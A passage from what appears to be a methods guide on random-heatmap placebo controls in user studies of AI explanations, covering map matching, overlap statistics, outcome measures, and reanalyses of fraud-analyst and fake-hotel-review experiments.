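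Some methods multiply each score by the pixel value. A black pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the weights are, and a white digit on a black background always stands out. Participants who see such a map still learn where the object is. This helps them in a task that depends on finding something, so the study underestimates the content effect. Scrambled-model maps are therefore safe only for methods whose maps really change when the weights do. Adebayo and colleagues also found that scrambling the top layers disrupts the signs of the scores almost immediately, so a map that shows only the size of each score can hide much of the change.

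The predictions should always come from the intact model. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) showed 54 people dog photographs with both the labels and the attributions from five versions of a classifier. This is a sensible way to test whether people can recognise an unreliable model, but it can't separate their reaction to the explanations from their reaction to the labels. Chu and colleagues kept the good model's predictions in every condition that included explanations. In one condition, the maps came from a second model trained on photographs whose backgrounds were brighter or darker depending on the person's age, and they often marked the wall behind the face. These maps were not random, since they accurately described the second model, but they had the texture of the good model's maps without explaining its predictions.

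A map can also be made without a model, like the bottom-up saliency maps described earlier or an edge detector's output. These maps look plausibly related to the picture and are the same every time. However, they often mark the main object, and the experimenter can't adjust how much they overlap with the real maps or average over several draws.

### What to match, and what happens if it doesn't

The table shows how a mismatch affects the measured content effect (real minus random highlights), assuming that a more convincing map raises the outcome. One would expect this if the outcome is agreement with the machine.

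| Property | Content effect comes out too small if random maps... | Content effect comes out too large if random maps... |
|---|---|---|
| Area covered | cover more, since people forgive excess | cover less, and look incomplete |
| Number and size of regions | have fewer, tidier regions | have many specks that look like noise |
| Colour range | use stronger colours | use faint colours, which some people read as none |
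| Word type | favour long or emotional words | favour words like "the" and "of" |
| Position | fall on the main object more often | fall on the background more often |
| Stability | stay fixed while the real maps vary | change between views of the same input |

Some of these directions reverse if the outcome is accuracy and random highlights mislead people. A convincing random map then lowers accuracy more than one that participants dismiss, so making the map look more convincing increases the content effect.

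Colour range is the easiest property to overlook, because attribution methods produce scores on different scales. The largest SHAP score in Jacovi and colleagues' data was 0.405, so they scaled all the scores so that the largest had full colour. Otherwise, the SHAP maps would have looked pale beside random maps that used the full colour range.

Giving each random map the same area as the real map for the same picture can reveal the network's prediction. For example, if the real maps cover a large area when the network predicts "train" and a small one otherwise, participants can learn to infer the prediction from the amount of colour. It is safer to match the distribution of areas over the whole set and assign the areas to pictures at random.

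### Accidental overlap

Some random highlights will land on the parts of the input that really did drive the prediction. If the real and random maps each mark *k* of a text's *N* words, every random highlight has a *k/N* chance of hitting a real one. The average overlap and the probability of no overlap are

$$\text{average overlap} = \frac{k^2}{N}, \qquad P(\text{no overlap}) = \binom{N-k}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}.$$

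When the real and random heatmaps each highlight 10 words of a 150-word text, they share 0.67 highlighted words on average, and none 49% of the time. In a 30-word text, they share 3.3 on average, and none only 0.6% of the time. In about one in six of these short texts, at least half of the randomly highlighted words are also highlighted in the real heatmap.

To see what this does to the results, return to the earlier equations, with *g* for the gain from any highlights, *c* for the gain from information and *h* for harm. Suppose that people gain from information in proportion to the number of genuine highlights they see. Random maps then deliver a fraction *f* = *k/N* of that gain, so

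$$Y_{\text{random}} - Y_{\text{none}} = g + fc - h, \qquad Y_{\text{real}} - Y_{\text{random}} = (1-f)\,c + h.$$

If the information is worth six points and random highlights do no harm, the measured content effect is 5.6 points for the 150-word texts but only 4 for the 30-word texts. The other two points for the 30-word texts are counted in the presence effect, where they can be mistaken for a placebo response.

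For images, the problem depends on how much of the frame the object fills. For example, a square object might sit in the middle of a square picture, and the random highlight might be a square patch a fifth as wide as the picture. The patch is equally likely to land anywhere inside the frame.

| Object's share of the picture | Average share of the patch on the object | Chance that the patch misses the object |
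|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 58% |
| 60% | 85% | 0% |

When the object fills 60% of the picture, the margin around it is narrower than the patch, so the patch always covers part of the object. On average, 85% of the patch falls on the object, because a patch that has to stay inside the frame seldom covers the edges of the picture. Pixel noise would put 60% of its colour on the object. A patch on the object may still miss the part the model used, such as a dog's ears, but it makes the map look sensible and may draw people's attention to the right animal.

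Forbidding any overlap with the real highlights would make the random map informative, because every word it highlighted would be one the real map left out. If each map highlights 10 words of a 30-word text, a participant who noticed the pattern could rule out the randomly highlighted words and look for the important ones among the other 20. The map would also mislead everyone else more reliably than one drawn by chance. It is better to leave the draws random, use longer texts or smaller highlights, and record the overlap of every map. Since the overlap varies by chance, researchers can check afterwards whether people did better with random maps that contained more of the real highlights.

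### One map per item or one per participant

If the experimenter draws one random map per item, all participants see the same highlights for that item. The experimenter can inspect every map in advance, but recruiting more participants won't average out a lucky draw. In a study with 20 short texts, two or three lucky maps could noticeably change the result. With many items, lucky draws average out. The hotel-review study had 320 reviews with five participants for each, so one map per review would be enough.

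Drawing a new map for each participant is better when a study has few items. Schuff and colleagues did this to get responses to many different maps rather than many responses to the same few. It is also better with shuffled classifier weights, because otherwise every participant would learn the same false rule.

In either design, a participant who sees an item twice should see the same map both times, unless the real method also varies from run to run. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, for example, people could look back at the training examples while answering test questions, so a change in a random map would have revealed that it was random.

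The experimenter should publish the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, so that others can reproduce the draws. Software updates can change what a seed produces, so the maps should be public too, along with a record of who saw which one. Descriptions in papers are a poor substitute because they can conflict. Lai and Tan write that they highlighted words by the weights of their linear classifier, but *Explanations are a Means to an End*, which reanalyses their data, says that the heatmaps came from LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simpler model. Anyone with the image files and the classifier could check which description is right and calculate how often the random highlights overlapped with the real ones.

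### Checks before recruiting

Experimenters can detect most mistakes in random maps by calculation, before running the study. They should measure the coloured area, number of separate regions and average colour of every real and random map, then compare the full distributions as well as the averages. For images, a map's JPEG file size is a convenient measure of clutter, because cluttered pictures compress badly. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* used this measure and found that simpler maps tended to be more useful in one of its three tasks. A difference in clutter between real and random maps could therefore affect the results by itself.

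To check position, Zhao and colleagues offer three overlap measures for images with a known object outline: the share of the object that the map covers, the share of the map that lies on the object, and their shared area divided by the total area they cover. The same measures can compare a random map with the real map for the same image. For maps without a clear boundary, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* lists similarity measures such as rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels' scores. Researchers should choose a measure before calculating the results, because different measures give different results. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found its original and scrambled maps more similar by ordinary correlation than by rank correlation.

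Random heatmaps should score at chance level, which is rarely zero. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) scored heatmaps by how well they located the edited part of an image, and random maps got 0.175 on one of its comparisons. An earlier run gave 0.131 because the code stretched each map over the whole image, although the model had received only a cropped part. Fixing the error raised the scores of the real methods even more. In a study with participants, the same bug would shift every real highlight away from what the model used and make the real maps look more like random ones. Viewing a few dozen maps overlaid on their images is usually enough to catch it.

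The experimenter should also test whether a simple classifier can predict the model's output from only the area, colours and positions of the random highlights. If it does better than guessing, the maps leak information about the output.

The last check is to show a few volunteers real and random maps without the inputs and ask which are real. Image maps appear on a blank background, and text maps appear over text with every letter replaced by an "x". The volunteers can judge only by the maps' appearance, so if they do clearly better than chance, the random maps need more work.

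## Choosing the task, the outcome measure and the instructions

Random highlights affect some outcomes more easily than others, so what experimenters can learn from a random-heatmap group depends on the task and the outcome measure.

### Reading each outcome against the control

Merely showing highlights easily changes how often participants agree with the model. If agreement rises equally with real and random highlights, participants are probably reacting to the look of the display. When the model is usually right, agreeing with it more often also raises accuracy, so experimenters who measure accuracy should also report agreement separately for the model's right and wrong answers.

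Discrimination is harder to raise, because someone who simply follows the machine more often will also accept more of its mistakes. Random highlights could still raise it by making people read each case more carefully. If real highlights raise discrimination and random ones don't, the content of the real highlights probably helped people judge the advice.

Uninformative heatmaps also can't easily raise simulatability, as long as participants can't guess the model's output from general knowledge. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, built such a task from computer-generated curves. Each curve varied at random and contained one added peak (Class A) or valley (Class B). The random variation produced many similar peaks and valleys, so participants needed the heatmap to find the added one. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then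 predicted the class that an "AI" would give to 20 more. There was no real AI, so Baer and colleagues could control exactly how much of the highlighted area covered the added peak or valley.

| Highlighting in the right place | Correct predictions | Named the right pattern afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 people |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

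Guessing would give 50%, which serves as the baseline here in place of a no-explanation group. Fully correct highlights added 19 points, but highlights that were 55% correct added only 2.5. The earlier calculation of accidental overlap assumed that people gain in proportion to the genuine highlights they see. If this result holds elsewhere, a random map that happens to overlap with the real one will often help less than that calculation implies.

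Self-reports are the most easily shifted outcome measure, and they are least informative for random heatmaps, the condition a random control depends on. In the same experiment, participants' ratings of the explanations tracked their own accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct.

### When the highlights give away the answer

Baer and colleagues could leave the heatmap on the screen during the test because it showed where to look but not whether to expect a peak or a valley. Many explanations reveal more. LIME, for example, gives each word or variable a positive or negative weight, and adding up the weights usually reveals what the model predicted. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) tested this with a simulated participant, an algorithm that learned from examples. Given only the LIME weights, the algorithm predicted the model's output correctly 86.3%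 of the time after 16 examples and 96.3% after 1,000.

A random control doesn't solve this problem, because only the real heatmap leaks the answer. The content effect will therefore be large even if people learn nothing that they could use on the next case. Random weights with random signs make the gap even larger, because they point to the wrong answer about half the time. Leakage matters only when the prediction is hidden.

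One remedy is to hide the signs, as Lai and Tan did. Another is to show explanations only during training, as Hase and Bansal did in their forward test. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the same new cases again. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations. But participants had also studied the examples twice and practised the test, and no group completed all the phases without explanations. Showing another group random highlights in the third phase would have shown how much people improve from repetition.

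Repetition can't have helped much in that study, because the changes in forward-test accuracy ranged from a 2.6-point loss to a 5.7-point gain, none of them significant. *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews* (2023) used the same four phases with 244 people, who each saw one of three kinds of explanation, and found no general benefit either. Training-only designs may also miss real benefits because participants have to remember what they learned, which some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they had trouble doing.

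### How often the machine should be wrong

Measuring discrimination requires cases in which the machine is wrong, and a machine with realistic accuracy produces few of them. If each participant sees 20 cases and the machine is right in 18, only two cases per person can be used to estimate agreement with wrong answers. If people agree with right and wrong answers at similar rates, this design needs about 2.8 times as many cases to estimate discrimination as precisely as one with ten right and ten wrong answers.

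*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) used equal numbers of right and wrong answers for a similar reason. If the machine is nearly always right, people who accept every answer are nearly always right too, and every explanation looks harmless. The study tested written explanations rather than heatmaps. High-school graduates each saw eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with a language model's answers, four right and four wrong. They judged whether each answer was correct and earned a bonus of $0.25 for each correct judgment.

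Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer. The others also saw either the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, so problem difficulty couldn't explain differences between groups on those four.

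| Shown with the answer | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Discrimination | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | 43.6% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | 40.9% |

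Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Their results only weakly support their conclusions that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is correct, and that only two-sided arguments help people tell right answers from wrong ones. False trust was highest in the group that saw no explanation, and people who saw reasoning traces told right answers from wrong ones as well as people who saw two-sided arguments. Only the one-sided argument made people accept more wrong answers, and the increase was small, at about four points.

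The differences are also uncertain. Each agreement rate comes from about 100 judgments, so the standard error of a difference in discrimination between two groups is roughly 10 points, even assuming independent judgments. The largest gain over the answer-only group was 15 points. There was no placebo group, so any gain from a trace could come from its content or from the extra time people spent on the problem.

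False trust depends heavily on the error rate. If people with reasoning traces behaved the same way but the machine were right 90% of the time, their false trust would fall from 41.9% to 7.4%, while discrimination would stay at 21 points. This makes discrimination easier to compare across studies, although people may well trust a machine less once they notice that it is often wrong. When the error rate is artificial, experimenters should avoid giving feedback during the test and tell every group the same thing about the machine's accuracy.

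The cases also need the right difficulty. People who said they immediately knew the answer to a problem judged the machine's answer correctly 80.0% of the time without an explanation and 63.6% with a trace. People who said they couldn't solve the problem judged correctly 46.7% of the time without an explanation and 58.9% with a trace. These subgroups are small, but the pattern is plausible because people who can check an answer themselves have little use for an explanation.

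In simulatability tests, participants should also know how often the model is wrong. Hase and Bansal, who balanced right and wrong predictions, used a screening test to check that participants knew this.

### The same fraud analysts, tested twice

People rarely have to predict a model's output as part of their job, and predicting it well may not lead to better decisions. Two fraud-detection studies tested explanations on professionals doing their usual work, and the second included random explanations.

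In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) recruited three professional fraud analysts to review payments to an online retailer. A model gave each payment a risk score, and the analysts saw only payments with intermediate scores, about which the model was unsure. Half the payments in the sample were fraudulent. The analysts first reviewed 200 payments with the transaction data alone, then 200 with the risk score added, then 300 with each of three attribution methods: LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter. Each explanation listed the six variables that contributed most to the score, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it.

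Accuracy was 62.0% with the data alone, 51.0% with the score and between 56.5% and 59.7% with explanations. The drop after adding the score was significant at the study's threshold of 0.10 (p = 0.08), but the partial recovery with explanations was not significant. Analysts took 59.5 seconds per payment with the data alone, 44.6 with the score and 43.0 to 50.3 with explanations.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts, retailer and model, but new payments. They kept the real 15% fraud rate among reviewed payments and let analysts escalate a suspicious payment to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 payments.

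The follow-up also added two placebo conditions. "Random" explanations listed six variables picked at random from those the model uses, so they looked plausible. "Irrelevant" explanations listed true but useless facts, such as the last two digits of the IP address. The red and green colours were random in both conditions.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also replaced accuracy as the main outcome with "percent dollar regret", the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer:

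$$\text{regret} = \frac{0.8 \times \text{value of legitimate payments blocked} + 3 \times \text{value of frauds approved}}{4 \times \text{value of all legitimate payments}}$$

The weights are estimates based on past transactions and conversations with the analysts. The 4 counts the sale itself plus future purchases worth three times as much. Blocking a legitimate payment costs only 0.8 times its value because the customer may pay another way and usually comes back. Approving a fraud costs three times its value, partly because it attracts more fraud. The study counted escalated payments as correct decisions but added ten minutes to the time for each. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, the shorter version published in 2024, reports the same results:

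| Shown to the analysts | Dollar regret | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Escalated | Seconds per payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| + SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| + TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
| + LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| + random explanation | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
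| + irrelevant explanation | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

Compared with showing the score alone, adding random explanations changed regret by 0.1 points and accuracy by 0.5, so there is no sign of a presence effect on either. Regret was slightly higher with real explanations than with random ones, but the study found no significant differences in regret or accuracy among the conditions that included an explanation.

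SHAP explanations slowed analysts by 16 seconds compared with the score alone (p = 0.01), and by 11 seconds compared with random explanations (p = 0.08). But much of this comes from the ten-minute penalty for escalating. Without it, analysts would average about 38 seconds with the score alone, 48 with SHAP and 49 with random explanations. On this calculation, the 11-second difference between SHAP and random explanations comes from how often analysts escalated.

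### How the metric changed the conclusion

In the follow-up, the risk score raised the analysts' accuracy from 76.6% to 82.2% (p = 0.03) but made no significant difference to dollar regret. With the score, analysts blocked fewer legitimate payments but caught hardly any more fraud, and missed fraud costs the retailer most. LIME had the highest accuracy of the seven conditions and also the worst regret.

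Accuracy is a particularly poor measure when one answer is rare. An analyst who approved every payment would be right 85% of the time, more often than the study's analysts were in any condition. But if all payments had the same value, that analyst's regret would be 13.2%, worse than that of the study's analysts in any condition.

The share of fraud in the sample also affects how the conditions compare on accuracy. In the 2021 study, analysts with the data alone caught more fraud than those with explanations, but they also blocked more legitimate payments. If analysts caught the same share of frauds and blocked the same share of legitimate payments in a sample with 15% fraud, accuracy would be 77.0% with the data alone, 72.1% with the score and 78.1% to 80.5% with explanations. This change in the fraud rate would be enough to move explanations ahead of the data alone.

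The two studies' findings on explanations differ less than the follow-up suggests. Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier study attributed a statistically significant increase in accuracy to explanations, but Jesus and colleagues say that the improvement over the score alone was not significant. The follow-up found no benefit from explanations on either metric. It changed the fraud rate, the options and the metric at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. It could also have missed a moderate effect on detection, since 500 payments contain only about 75 frauds.

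Self-reports would have led to a third conclusion. Analysts said they were sure of their decision 24% of the time with the score alone, 27% with SHAP and 36% with LIME. Their confidence with random and irrelevant explanations was about the same as with the score alone, and they rated the available information as worse than when they had only the data. The content of the explanations clearly affected how the analysts felt but did not measurably improve their decisions.

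### Assigning people to conditions

In the fraud studies, every analyst worked under every condition because only three analysts were available. This removes differences in skill between groups, but it mixes the effect of each condition with that of its position in the sequence. In the follow-up, the analysts saw SHAP explanations first and the placebo explanations last. Amarasinghe and colleagues point out that the analysts may have learned by then to ignore explanations that didn't help.

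When enough people are available, each participant should see only one kind of heatmap. Someone who has seen real heatmaps can recognise random ones by comparison, and someone who sees random heatmaps first may learn to ignore the real ones. If there are too few participants for this, the experimenter should at least vary the order and compare the groups on their first condition alone.

All groups should judge the same cases. Comprehension checks should come before random assignment, as in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, where people who failed twice were not assigned to a condition. If the check comes afterwards, a confusing random heatmap could cause one group to lose more people than another.

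The random group's practice examples should also have random highlights. If the highlights were real, participants would learn something true about the model before the test began. When heatmaps appear only during training, the practice examples are the whole treatment, so giving the random group real highlights would leave the study without a control group.

Feedback during practice lets people learn from real highlights, but it also lets them discover that random ones are useless. In the curve experiment, the group with fully correct heatmaps was performing above chance by the seventh practice trial, while the other groups never clearly did so. Participants who notice that the highlights don't help may stop looking at them, which would shrink any presence effect. Feedback therefore suits a study of what people can learn from heatmaps better than one of how they first react to them.

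### What participants may be told

The instructions have to be identical in every group that sees highlights, or the experiment will also measure the effect of the wording. Telling participants that "the highlights show what the computer based its answer on" would be false for the random group. A neutral instruction such as "Some words are highlighted, and you may use the highlights as you wish" can be given truthfully to every group, but it may make real heatmaps less convincing than they would be in a product, and so lead the study to understate both effects.

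A third option is to tell all participants at the start that some of them will see highlights unrelated to the machine's reasoning, and that they will learn at the end which kind they saw. Placebo trials of drugs use a similar form of consent. This is honest, but it can make participants suspicious. A later section covers experiments that deliberately vary what people believe about the highlights. If the study needs the false sentence, the experimenter should get an ethics board's approval for the deception and explain it to participants afterwards.

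Instructions should also say how to treat the task. Interviews after the fraud study showed that some analysts had checked the values listed in the explanations, which they might not have done at work. This may account for some of the extra time. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest reminding participants to handle the cases as they normally would.

To find out whether people noticed that the highlights were random, the experimenter can ask at the end, before revealing anything, how they think the highlights were chosen. An open question is better than "did you suspect that they were random?", which suggests the answer. Some people will call real highlights random too, so the real-heatmap group should get the same question, and the experimenter should compare how much more often the random group gives that answer.

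The debriefing should tell participants which highlights they saw and correct anything false they may have learned from them. This matters more if the task resembles decisions they make in daily life, such as judging medical symptoms or suspicious emails. If experimenters pay for correct answers, as Palod and colleagues did, and random highlights mislead people, the control group will earn less through no fault of its own. The experimenters can top up that group's bonuses afterwards to match the other groups' average.

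## When random highlights make people follow the machine more

Random explanations barely changed the fraud analysts' decisions, but in Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, random highlights made people agree with a classifier far more often. The classifier was usually right, so people also became more accurate. The published figures are detailed enough to work out where the extra accuracy came from.

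### The hotel-review experiment

The reviews came from an existing collection of 1,600, covering 20 hotels in Chicago. Half were genuine reviews from TripAdvisor, and the other half were fakes written by crowdworkers. Lai and Tan trained a linear classifier on 80% of the collection and kept the remaining 320 reviews for the experiment. The classifier labelled 87% of those correctly. People working alone got 51.1% right, which is about chance.

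Each condition had 80 US-based crowdworkers, who each judged 20 reviews. Nobody could take part twice. Participants first practised on three reviews and saw the correct answer after each one. The practice screens looked the same as the main task's, so the random group presumably practised with random highlights too. Everyone who finished earned a dollar, plus two cents for each correct answer.

Five of the groups saw the classifier's label ("genuine" or "deceptive") beside each review. The first saw only the label. The second also saw the real heatmap, which highlighted ten words, and the third saw ten random words highlighted instead. The fourth also saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. The fifth also saw a statement that the classifier was about 87% accurate, which the other four groups were not told.

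| Shown with each review | Agreement | When the machine was right | When it was wrong | Discrimination | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label alone | 64.4% | 65.1% | 60.0% | 5.1 points | 61.9% |
| + random highlights | 73.4% | 74.5% | 65.9% | 8.6 points | 69.3% |
| + similar reviews | 74.8% | 75.5% | 69.8% | 5.7 points | 69.7% |
| + real heatmap | 78.7% | 79.4% | 74.1% | 5.3 points | 72.5% |
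| + stated 87% accuracy | 79.6% | 81.1% | 69.8% | 11.3 points | 74.6% |

The doctoral thesis *Empowering Humans in Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, 2022) gives the same figures. It also repeats the original description of the highlights as the classifier's own weights, which counts against the later claim that they came from LIME.

The presence effect on agreement (random highlights versus the label alone) is 9.0 points, and the content effect (real versus random highlights) is 5.3. Dividing the presence effect by the total gain gives the share of the gain that random highlights reproduce:

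$$\frac{Y_{\text{random}} - Y_{\text{none}}}{Y_{\text{real}} - Y_{\text{none}}} = \frac{73.4 - 64.4}{78.7 - 64.4} = \frac{9.0}{14.3} = 63\%$$

Nearly two thirds of the increase in agreement appeared even when the highlighted words had nothing to do with the classifier. So did 7.4 points of the 10.6-point increase in accuracy, or 70%.

This share is easy to understand but less precise than it looks. Even if all 1,600 judgments in each group were independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 63% would run from about 44% to 81%. The share also becomes unreliable when real heatmaps have little effect, because the calculation then divides by a number close to zero. For discrimination, random highlights added 3.5 points and real ones added 0.2, which gives a meaningless share of 1,750%. Researchers should therefore report the two effects alongside the share, and leave the share out when the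 total gain could plausibly be zero.

### How more agreement became more accuracy

Rearranging the earlier formula for accuracy on tasks with two possible answers shows what extra agreement is worth. As before, *p* is the machine's accuracy. Let *u* be agreement when the machine is right and *w* agreement when it is wrong, so that overall agreement *A* is

$$A = pu + (1-p)w$$

In this notation, the earlier formula is

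$$\text{accuracy} = pu + (1-p)(1-w).$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes *u* and leaves

$$\text{accuracy} = A + (1-p)(1-2w).$$

The published figures fit this formula. With *p* = 87%, it gives 64.4 + 13 × (1 − 1.20) = 61.8% for the label alone and 78.7 + 13 × (1 − 1.482) = 72.4% for the real heatmap. The reported values are 61.9% and 72.5%, and rounding could explain the differences.

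The formula also gives the accuracy the random group would have had if its members could not tell good advice from bad. Suppose they had followed the machine 73.4% of the time both when it was right and when it was wrong. Then *w* would equal *A*, and their accuracy would have been 73.4 + 13 × (1 − 1.468) = 67.3%, which is 5.4 points above the group that saw only the label. The random group's actual accuracy was 69.3%, so greater willingness to follow a good classifier is enough to explain most of its 7.4-point gain.

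The whole gain can be split in the same way. Let *D* be discrimination, *u* − *w*. The equation for *A* implies that *w* = *A* − *pD*, and substituting this into the formula gives

$$\text{accuracy} = (1-p) + (2p-1)A + 2p(1-p)D.$$

In this experiment, each extra point of agreement added 0.74 points to accuracy, while each extra point of discrimination added only 0.23. Discrimination had a smaller effect because the classifier made few mistakes for people to catch.

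| Added to the label | Gain in accuracy | From agreeing more | From discriminating better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random highlights | 7.4 points | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Similar reviews | 7.8 points | 7.7 | 0.1 |
| Real heatmap | 10.6 points | 10.6 | 0.0 |
| Stated 87% accuracy | 12.7 points | 11.2 | 1.4 |

(Some rows don't add up exactly because the published percentages are rounded.)

On these figures, the real heatmap's entire benefit came from people deferring more to the classifier. Discrimination is hard to measure here because each group made only about 208 judgments on reviews that the classifier got wrong. Even assuming independent judgments, the 95% interval for the change in discrimination between the label alone and the real heatmap extends more than nine points in either direction. This uncertainty hardly affects the conclusion about accuracy, because even a ten-point improvement in discrimination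 would have added only 2.3 points of accuracy, compared with more than ten from the extra agreement.

If random highlights make people agree with the machine more often, the effect on people's accuracy depends on how accurate the machine is. A nine-point rise in agreement that left discrimination unchanged would add 6.7 points of accuracy with an 87% accurate machine, 4.5 points with a 75% accurate one and nothing with one that was right half the time. With a machine that was right 40% of the time, it would lower accuracy by 1.8 points.

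*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) interpreted the hotel-review results similarly. It noted that people had become more willing to accept the classifier's answers, right or wrong, and that this helped only because the classifier was so much better than they were. In the paper's own experiment, people predicted incomes with a machine that was right 75% of the time, while their own accuracy was 63%. SHAP charts raised neither their agreement with the machine nor their accuracy. Only nine people saw the charts, though, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect as large as the one Lai and Tan found.

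### Did real highlights work beyond placebo?

Lai and Tan interpret the gap between 78.7% and 73.4% agreement (p < 0.001) as a sign that people can extract valuable information from the classifier's weights, "beyond 'the placebo effect'". A later section examines whether the gap remains after correcting for repeated judgments by the same people. Even if it does, it is unclear what the information was good for.

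Compared with random highlights, real ones raised agreement with the classifier's right answers by 4.9 points, from 74.5% to 79.4%, and with its wrong answers by 8.2 points, from 65.9% to 74.1%. If the real highlights had helped people judge the advice, agreement should have risen mainly where the classifier was right. Accuracy was still 3.2 points higher with real highlights, but only because people followed the classifier more. The extra agreement added 3.9 points, and the smaller gap between agreement with right and wrong answers subtracted about 0.7.

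This doesn't show that random highlights made people better at spotting errors. Lai and Tan found a significant difference between agreement with right and wrong answers in the random group (p = 0.015) but not in the real-heatmap group. A significant result in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. Their discrimination scores differ by only 3.3 points, and the standard error of that difference is nearly five points.

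People may have understood the real highlights without becoming better at catching mistakes. A linear classifier uses the same word weights whether its prediction is right or wrong. Someone who has learned that "my" suggests a fake review will find the label "deceptive" more convincing on a review full of highlighted "my"s, including a genuine review that the classifier has mislabelled. In that case the content of the highlights does affect people, as Lai and Tan propose, but it makes them more likely to accept the classifier's label whether or not it is correct.

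Another group's results give some independent evidence that the real highlights were informative. This group saw the real heatmap without the label, so they had no advice to follow, and the shading did not show which answer a word supported. They were right 57.6% of the time, compared with 51.1% for people who saw only the review (p < 0.001). Lai and Tan suspect that even this gain depended on the three practice reviews, where people could see which words went with fakes. But no group saw random highlights without the label, so some of the 6.5-point gain could have come from highlighting making people read more carefully.

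The 5.3-point gap in agreement could also reflect the type of word highlighted, which Lai and Tan did not match. If the gap disappeared when random highlights were matched for word length and part of speech, word type would probably explain it. If it remained, Lai and Tan's explanation would be more credible.

Participants' opinions can't show whether the heatmaps helped them. An exit survey asked whether the hints had been useful. In the real-heatmap group, people who said yes were right 77.6% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the others. The group that saw the stated accuracy and the random group, whose highlights contained nothing useful, also showed significant differences in the same direction. This is probably because people who called the hints useful had followed the label more often.

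### A machine with a stated accuracy of 50%

Lai and Tan also tested the effect of giving people a false figure for the classifier's accuracy. They changed only the percentage in the sentence beside the labels.

| Stated accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.4% | 61.9% |
| 50%, "correct 5 out of 10 times" | 66.8% | 65.1% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 70.1% |
| 60% | 76.9% | 72.7% |
| 70% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
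| 87% (true) | 79.6% | 74.6% |

Telling people that the classifier was 50% accurate raised their agreement with it by 10.1 points, slightly more than random highlights did. A classifier with that accuracy on a two-answer question is no better than a coin flip, so its advice deserves no weight. The formula implies that people given the accuracy figure followed the classifier about 76% of the time when it was right and about 67% when it was wrong, compared with 74.5% and 65.9% for people shown random highlights. The two groups behaved in almost the same way, though neither the accuracy figure nor the highlights gave them a good reason to trust the label.

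This makes it less likely that the presence effect is specific to highlights. Lai and Tan conclude more broadly that adding even irrelevant details can increase trust in a machine. With only a random-heatmap control, researchers can't tell whether a sentence, a number or an icon would have had the same effect. To find out, they could add a group that sees the label with equally uninformative text.

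One result suggests that the effect depends on people not thinking through what they have been told. When participants were also told that 50% meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", agreement fell to 66.8%, which was not significantly different from the label alone (p = 0.157). A similar addition to a stated accuracy of 60% reduced agreement only from 76.9% to 74.3%. This remedy has no obvious equivalent for highlights, since a random heatmap contains no claim to clarify.

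People who were told the classifier's true accuracy, 87%, did slightly better than people who saw the real heatmap, with 74.6% accuracy against 72.5%. Agreement was nearly the same in the two groups, so most of the difference came from discrimination, which was 11.3 points with the stated accuracy and 5.3 with the heatmap. This is puzzling, because the same number appeared beside every review and couldn't show which ones the classifier had got wrong. It may be chance, since the six-point difference is only a little larger than its standard error. If a designer wants people to follow a good classifier more often, a sentence stating its accuracy did at least as well as the heatmap. People in that group also finished in 8.3 minutes on average, the shortest time in any condition of the main experiment.

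### Reanalyses and later experiments

No one appears to have directly replicated the study with new participants, though other researchers have reanalysed the original data. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) returned to fake reviews to test tutorials that teach people the classifier's patterns before they start, because they suspected that people gain little from highlights they haven't been taught to read.

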